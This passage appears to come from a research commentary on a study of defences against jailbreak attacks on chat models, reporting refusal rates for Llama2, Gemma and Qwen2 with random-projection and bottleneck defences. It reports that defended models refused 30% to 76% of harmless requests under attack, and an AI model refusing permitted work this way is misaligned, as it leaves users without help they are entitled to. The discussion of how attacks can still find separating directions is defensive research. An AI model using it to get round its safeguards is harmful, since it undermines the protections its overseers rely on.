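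The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused under attack. The figures in brackets are for models with the extra training but no projection. Without an attack, the original models refused 92% to 99% of them.

| Model | Original | Random projection | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 3% | 94% (66%) | 95% (55%) |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 41% | 90% (37%) | 82% (0%) |
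| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 11% | 89% (14%) | 23% (8%) |

The projections clearly add protection beyond the extra training, except for the bottleneck in Qwen2, where the gain is small. It's less clear that lower dimensionality is the reason. The random projection affects only how one head per layer distributes its attention, and the layer's output keeps its full width. The bottleneck narrows the activations at one point, but later layers can spread them out again. If a layer already had most of its variance in a few hundred components, a bottleneck of 2,048 dimensions might barely change its component count. Inserting a full-width layer of the same kind and measuring the count in each version would help separate the effect of dimension from that of changing the network's structure.

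Under attack, models with either defence still refused 30% to 76% of harmless requests, compared with 1% or less for the original models without an attack. The random projection also made Llama2 much worse at tasks unlike its training data, including school mathematics and summarising conversations, while the bottleneck largely preserved its performance.

Teo and colleagues also plotted the activations of the defended Llama2 models along their first two principal components, where harmful and harmless requests no longer formed separate groups. A direction that separates them could still exist but have too little variance to appear in the plot, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs. Training a linear classifier on all the components would show whether an attacker could still find such a direction.
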